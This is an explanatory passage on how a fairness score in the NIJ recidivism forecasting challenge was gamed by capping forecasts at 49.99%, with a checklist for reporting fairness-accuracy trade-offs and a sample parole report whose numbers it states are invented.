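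In *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*, Mohler and Porter (2021) showed that teams could score well by never predicting an arrest. They took an ordinary linear regression and lowered every forecast of 50% or more to 49.99%. They also tried more elaborate methods, including a fairness penalty. The data covered 18,028 cases, half of which were used for testing. About 30% of the people in the data were arrested within a year.

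| Model | Squared error | False positives, Black | False positives, white | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.192 | 4.8% | 3.0% | 0.793 |
| With a fairness penalty | 0.193 | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.794 |
| With forecasts cut to 49.99% | 0.192 | 0% | 0% | 0.808 |

The trick works because squared error hardly penalises it. For somebody with a 60% chance of arrest, a forecast of 60% has an expected squared error of 0.24, and a forecast of 49.99% has one of 0.25. If a tenth of people are in this position, lowering their forecasts to 49.99% reduces the score by about 0.001, but removing the 1.8-point difference in false positive rates raises it by about 0.015.

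As Mohler and Porter say, such forecasts are useless in practice, because an agency needs to know who is at high risk and may need help. Everybody above the cutoff now has the same score, so the agency cannot tell a 90% risk from a 51% risk. AUC would reflect some of that loss, since pairs that the model previously ordered correctly become ties. Requiring every team to flag the same number of people would have prevented the trick.

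The 50% cutoff made the problem worse. It was far above the 30% arrest rate, so ordinary models flagged few people and had small gaps to begin with. Mohler and Porter found that moving the cutoff further from the arrest rate reduced the differences between methods. They recommend comparing error rates and costs over a range of cutoffs.

Some teams used the trick. Mohler and Porter applied it to their forecasts for women and came first, third and second in the three rounds of the fairness category. In the rounds where they did not adjust their forecasts for men, they did not place in the top five. Wheeler (2021) reports in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge* that his team also biased its predictions to meet the fairness criterion. In a later post, he explains that this meant rating nobody as high-risk, and warns that fairness penalties can have unwanted results.

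The National Institute of Justice observed that the winners had smaller fairness penalties than other teams, and suggested that fairness had improved along with accuracy. That is weak evidence, because some winners avoided a penalty by flagging nobody.

The ranking was also largely a matter of chance. *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025) reports that winning scores often differed only in the fifth or sixth decimal place, with no practical difference in performance. Mohler and Porter's standard errors for their fairness scores were 0.002 to 0.005, hundreds of times larger than those differences.

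### What to report

A reader can judge a claimed trade-off if the study provides the following:

- The fairness measure, the threshold or list length, and whether the system may use group membership. In the parole contest, a badly placed cutoff made ordinary models look almost fair.
- The number of positives and negatives from each group in the test data. With only 20 positives in one group, equally accurate scores showed an average gap of 0.05.
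- The difference between the models on the same cases, with a paired interval. Ignoring the pairing made a real loss of 0.02 look like noise.
- The largest loss that would be acceptable, fixed in advance. Without it, a small study that finds nothing significant can pass for proof that fairness is free.
- The number of settings tried and the data used to choose among them. Picking the best of 20 equal models on the test data added 0.016 to its apparent AUC.
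- The best unconstrained model from an equally thorough search, and a mixture with a constant prediction. Some published curves start well short of the accuracy that was available.
- Several training runs and the spread between them. Changing the seed moved some parole forecasts by 10 percentage points.
- Every model chosen on validation data, including those that did badly on the test. A curve of survivors is partly a record of luck.
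- Each group's results before and after the repair. Two false positive rates of zero gave a perfect gap and a useless forecast.
- The parts of any combined score. The area under the trade-off curve favoured a method that was eight points less accurate at the limit that mattered.
- How the outcomes were recorded, and for whom. Biased labels can make a repair that improves accuracy look like one that reduces it.

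The sample report below is invented, including all its numbers. A parole service can closely supervise 1,000 of 20,000 people, and wants people who will not be arrested for a violent crime to face the same risk of close supervision in both groups. It trained its models on people released in 2022, chose λ = 0.5 from ten values using people released in 2023, and tested once on people released in 2024. The models did not use group membership as an input. Group A had 800 positives (people arrested for a violent crime) and 15,200 negatives, and group B had 200 positives and 3,800 negatives. The service had decided to accept a loss of up to 2.5 percentage points in precision. The loss of AUC ranged from 0.006 to 0.010 over ten seeds, and the table shows a typical run. The outcomes are recorded arrests, which may not reflect offending equally well in both groups.

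| Measure (invented numbers) | No penalty | With penalty | Change, with 95% paired interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.874 | 0.866 | −0.008 (−0.012 to −0.003) |
| AUC within A | 0.882 | 0.872 | −0.010 (−0.015 to −0.005) |
| AUC within B | 0.847 | 0.843 | −0.004 (−0.015 to 0.007) |
| Precision in the top 1,000 | 40.0% | 39.0% | −1.0 points (−2.1 to 0.1) |
| False positive rate, A | 2.5% | 3.2% | +0.7 points (0.5 to 0.9) |
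| False positive rate, B | 5.8% | 3.3% | −2.5 points (−3.0 to −2.0) |
| True positive rate, A | 38.8% | 40.3% | +1.5 points (0.7 to 2.3) |
| True positive rate, B | 45.0% | 34.0% | −11.0 points (−16 to −6) |

The loss of precision is within the service's limit, and the false positive rates are almost equal. But the service now misses 22 more of the 200 people in group B who go on to be arrested for a violent crime (last row), which neither overall AUC nor precision shows.
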